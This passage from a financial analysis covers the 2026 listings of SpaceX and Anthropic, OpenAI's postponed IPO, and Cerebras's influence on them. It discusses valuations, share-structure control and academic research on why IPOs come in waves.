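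Index rules also created some of the demand. Nasdaq had changed them in March so that very large companies could enter the Nasdaq-100 after 15 trading days instead of three months or more. Funds that track the index then had to buy SpaceX regardless of its price, and other investors could buy early to sell to them. Scott Galloway, a marketing professor at New York University, expected $30 billion to $50 billion of forced purchases. Only about 5% of the company's shares were available to trade, so purchases that large could move the price substantially.

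Independent analysts valued SpaceX at less than its offer price implied. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at the same university, valued the rocket, satellite and AI businesses separately and reached a total of about $1.3 trillion. Morningstar estimated fair value at $780 billion. The shares peaked at $211 soon after listing, then fell when SpaceX sold $25 billion of bonds just weeks after its large share sale. They were below $135 about a month after the debut and had lost roughly half their peak value by late July.

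SpaceX's shares later recovered, since *SpaceX Falls 5%, Breaks Below IPO Price* (Moadel, 2026) described them as falling below the offer price again on 20 November. They fell that day because lenders had reportedly objected to Musk's plan to launch into orbit the AI chips that secured their loans. Cerebras's investors had no such worry, which is another reason to be careful about treating the two share prices as measures of the same thing.

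### Anthropic's accounts and control structure

Anthropic filed confidentially in June, according to Parekh, and publicly on 26 October. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier and about 80 times Cerebras's. Quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third, which implies revenue of roughly $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second.

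Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, about 3% of revenue, after an operating profit the quarter before. It blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Cerebras's operating loss in the same quarter was larger than its revenue.

Anthropic's net loss was far bigger, at $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for stock. When the stock rises, the right to exchange becomes more valuable, and the company may have to record that increase as a loss even though it pays out no cash. Cerebras's contract with G42 had distorted its 2024 results in much the same way. The more serious figure in Anthropic's filing is about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

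Public shareholders have almost no say in how Anthropic handles those commitments. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly own company stock. On almost everything else, a holding company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the vote through one special share. The founders would keep that vote even after giving away 80% of their equity, as each has pledged to do. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, though it can be amended.

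Unlike Cerebras's founders, Anthropic's had control from the first day of trading and can keep it with almost no economic stake. This is close to the situation that researchers who study unequal voting rights warn about. The trust is meant to limit the founders' control, since they do not choose most of the directors. But it serves the company's public mission, and outside shareholders cannot count on it to put their returns first.

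### Anthropic's offering and first weeks of trading

Anthropic (2026) launched its roadshow on 10 November, offering 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Parekh reports that banks had received different terms the night before, which the company withdrew within hours and replaced with a slightly smaller, lower-priced offering. The price range implied a fully diluted value of $1.26 trillion to $1.4 trillion, compared with about $2 trillion in earlier talk.

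Eight days later, demand was strong enough for 980 million Anthropic shares to sell at $83, including 23.6 million from existing holders (Anthropic, 2026). Cerebras had met excess orders almost entirely by raising its price, while Anthropic raised its price by 12% from the middle of the range and also sold 19% more shares, so more of the investors who wanted stock could get it. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that the IPO was the largest on record and that the company set aside up to 20% of the shares for individual investors. *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) puts the total raised at $81.3 billion.

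The final total was higher still. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic's IPO closed with 1.127 billion shares sold, which means the banks used their whole over-allotment option. Those shares account for $93.5 billion, and the other $26 billion came from a private sale of stock to companies in the AI chip supply chain. Suppliers gain when a customer has more money to spend on their products, so their purchases are weaker evidence of Anthropic's value than a pension fund's would be. The same was true of Nvidia's order in the CoreWeave offering.

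Investors paid a lower multiple of revenue for Anthropic than for Cerebras. At $83 a share, Anthropic's fully diluted value was about $1.5 trillion, or 22 times its annualized revenue for the latest quarter. At $185 a share, Cerebras's multiple on the same basis was about 83. SpaceX's value was 95 times its full-year 2025 revenue.

US indexes were at seven-month lows when Anthropic started trading, but its shares still closed their first day at just over $97, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. The Dow Jones index lost 8% that week. On 24 November, Anthropic's shares fell 9% to below $83, even though three brokers had just published optimistic price targets. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*, notes that CoreWeave and Nebius each lost 8% the same morning, so much of the fall probably had little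 to do with Anthropic.

The rebound was just as fast. From a low of $73.85, the shares reached $106.45 at the close on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). Index rules may have helped. If Nasdaq treats Anthropic as it treated SpaceX, funds that track the Nasdaq-100 would have to buy the shares around 10 December, so traders had a strong reason to buy before then. A price that moves by more than 40% in a week is a poor measure of what investors think a company is worth over several years.

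### OpenAI's postponement

OpenAI has not yet listed, although Sam Altman had hoped for an offering in the fourth quarter of 2026. *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (PYMNTS, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report of 25 June that the company might wait until 2027 because of swings in technology shares. A few days later, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported instead that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion.

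OpenAI's official explanation, given in September, differed from the earlier ones. The company ruled out a 2026 listing and said safety was the priority amid growing concern about the pace of AI development (The National, 2026, *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*). Altman told Fortune that the company would not rush (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*).

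The safety explanation may be sincere. A listed company has to publish results every quarter, and a pause in development that costs it revenue would immediately affect its share price. But OpenAI was considering a delay for financial reasons almost three months before it cited safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for AI companies to slow down before Altman did, and Anthropic still went public.

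Events since September suggest that price was a large part of the problem. OpenAI had hoped to raise $30 billion privately at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors showed less interest than it expected, so it cut its target to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. It now plans to list in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026)). By 2 December it had found about $11 billion, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026). The same article puts OpenAI's operating losses at nearly 24 times Anthropic's. If that ratio refers to the third quarter, OpenAI lost about $13.6 billion in three months.

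Many investors are interested in OpenAI at a price 47% above its spring valuation of $852 billion, but it has yet to complete its funding round. Its trouble matters more to Cerebras's shareholders than any other company's listing does, because its commitment to buy computing from Cerebras is at least as large as the entire round.

### Why offerings come in waves

Economists have studied for decades whether one company's IPO leads to others. Michelle Lowry and William Schwert's *IPO Market Cycles* (2002), which used monthly US data from 1960 to 1997, found that more companies go public after months of high first-day returns. The effect runs mainly from returns to the number of later IPOs.

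Lowry and Schwert then looked at individual offerings to find out why. Between filing and pricing, companies learn what investors will pay. Good news leads to high first-day returns because the offer price only partly adjusts to it, as Hanley documented, and it also encourages other companies to file. They also found that average first-day returns at the time a company files do not help predict that company's first-day return. A company that files soon after a success like Cerebras's is therefore acting on information about valuations, and has no particular reason to expect a 68% jump of its own.

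*Evidence of Information Spillovers in the Production of Investment Banking Services* (2003), by Lawrence Benveniste, Alexander Ljungqvist, William Wilhelm and a colleague, addresses the question of influence more directly because it includes companies that filed to list and then withdrew. It found that companies adjust their terms, and decide whether to go ahead, based on how other companies' offerings are doing at the time. It also found that first-day returns tend to be higher when there are more offerings across the whole market, but lower when more related companies list at about the same time.

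The paper's explanation is that investors have to research how to value a new kind of company, and they want cheap shares in return. If the first company in an industry bears that whole cost, every company would rather go second. A bank that handles several related offerings can spread the cost among them, so each company can discount its shares less.

The AI listings partly fit this explanation. Morgan Stanley was a lead bank for all four companies in the table at the start of this section, and it would have learned from the limit orders it collected for Cerebras which funds wanted AI shares and at what price. First-day returns fell from 68% to 19% and then 17%. But SpaceX and Anthropic were also far larger and better known than Cerebras, which alone would make their shares easier to value. Three offerings are too few to separate the two explanations.

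Other research explains why listings cluster without assuming that companies influence one another. Lowry's *Why Does IPO Volume Fluctuate So Much?* (2003) found that IPO volume fluctuates mainly because of changes in companies' need for capital and investors' optimism. Lubos Pastor and Pietro Veronesi argue in *Rational IPO Waves* (2005) that owners wait to go public until market conditions are good, so many list at the same time. On that view, Cerebras, SpaceX and Anthropic listed within seven months of one another because they all needed enormous sums for computing equipment and share prices had recovered in April.

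### Whether Cerebras changed anyone's plans

The timing suggests that Cerebras's listing had little influence on the largest companies' plans to go public. SpaceX had filed confidentially by 1 April, before Cerebras filed publicly. The 68% jump in Cerebras's shares does not seem to have changed SpaceX's terms either, since SpaceX raised the $75 billion reported in the spring, at almost exactly the valuation reported then.

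Anthropic was already considering an October listing in March, so the confidential draft it submitted in the month after Cerebras listed does not appear to have been a response. The middle of its first range was $61 billion, close to what bankers had expected in March. Its valuation rose a great deal in between, but so did its revenue, and Cerebras's shares had lost two-thirds of their first-day value by the time Anthropic set a price.

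OpenAI is the only large company that changed its listing timetable after May, and it chose to wait. The first report of a possible delay came two days after Cerebras's shares fell on its first results, so Cerebras was part of the volatility that worried OpenAI's advisers, though probably a small part. SpaceX was worth dozens of times as much, and its shares were falling from their peak in the same weeks.

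No banker or executive involved in these three offerings appears to have said publicly that Cerebras's listing changed a decision. The claims that it did come mostly from venture investors, who were making predictions in May. They have an interest in encouraging the idea because they get their money back when their companies list. US technology IPOs had fallen from 121 in 2021 to 31 in 2025, and many funds had been waiting a long time for their companies to list.

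Cerebras's listing is more likely to have affected smaller companies, since few of them had committed to a date. The Next Web argued in May that Cerebras had shown only that the market was open to AI companies, and it named Databricks, Canva and Discord among the older private companies still waiting to list. VIDA Global's poor debut that same week suggested that even an AI product might not be enough for a successful listing.

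Lowry and Schwert's results also give a reason to expect only a modest effect. In their data, the average return across all offerings predicts new filings, and the average for May was weak despite Cerebras. A company that began preparing after 14 May would usually have needed until the autumn to list. By then it would have seen Cerebras's shares fall below $185, and it could easily have decided to wait.
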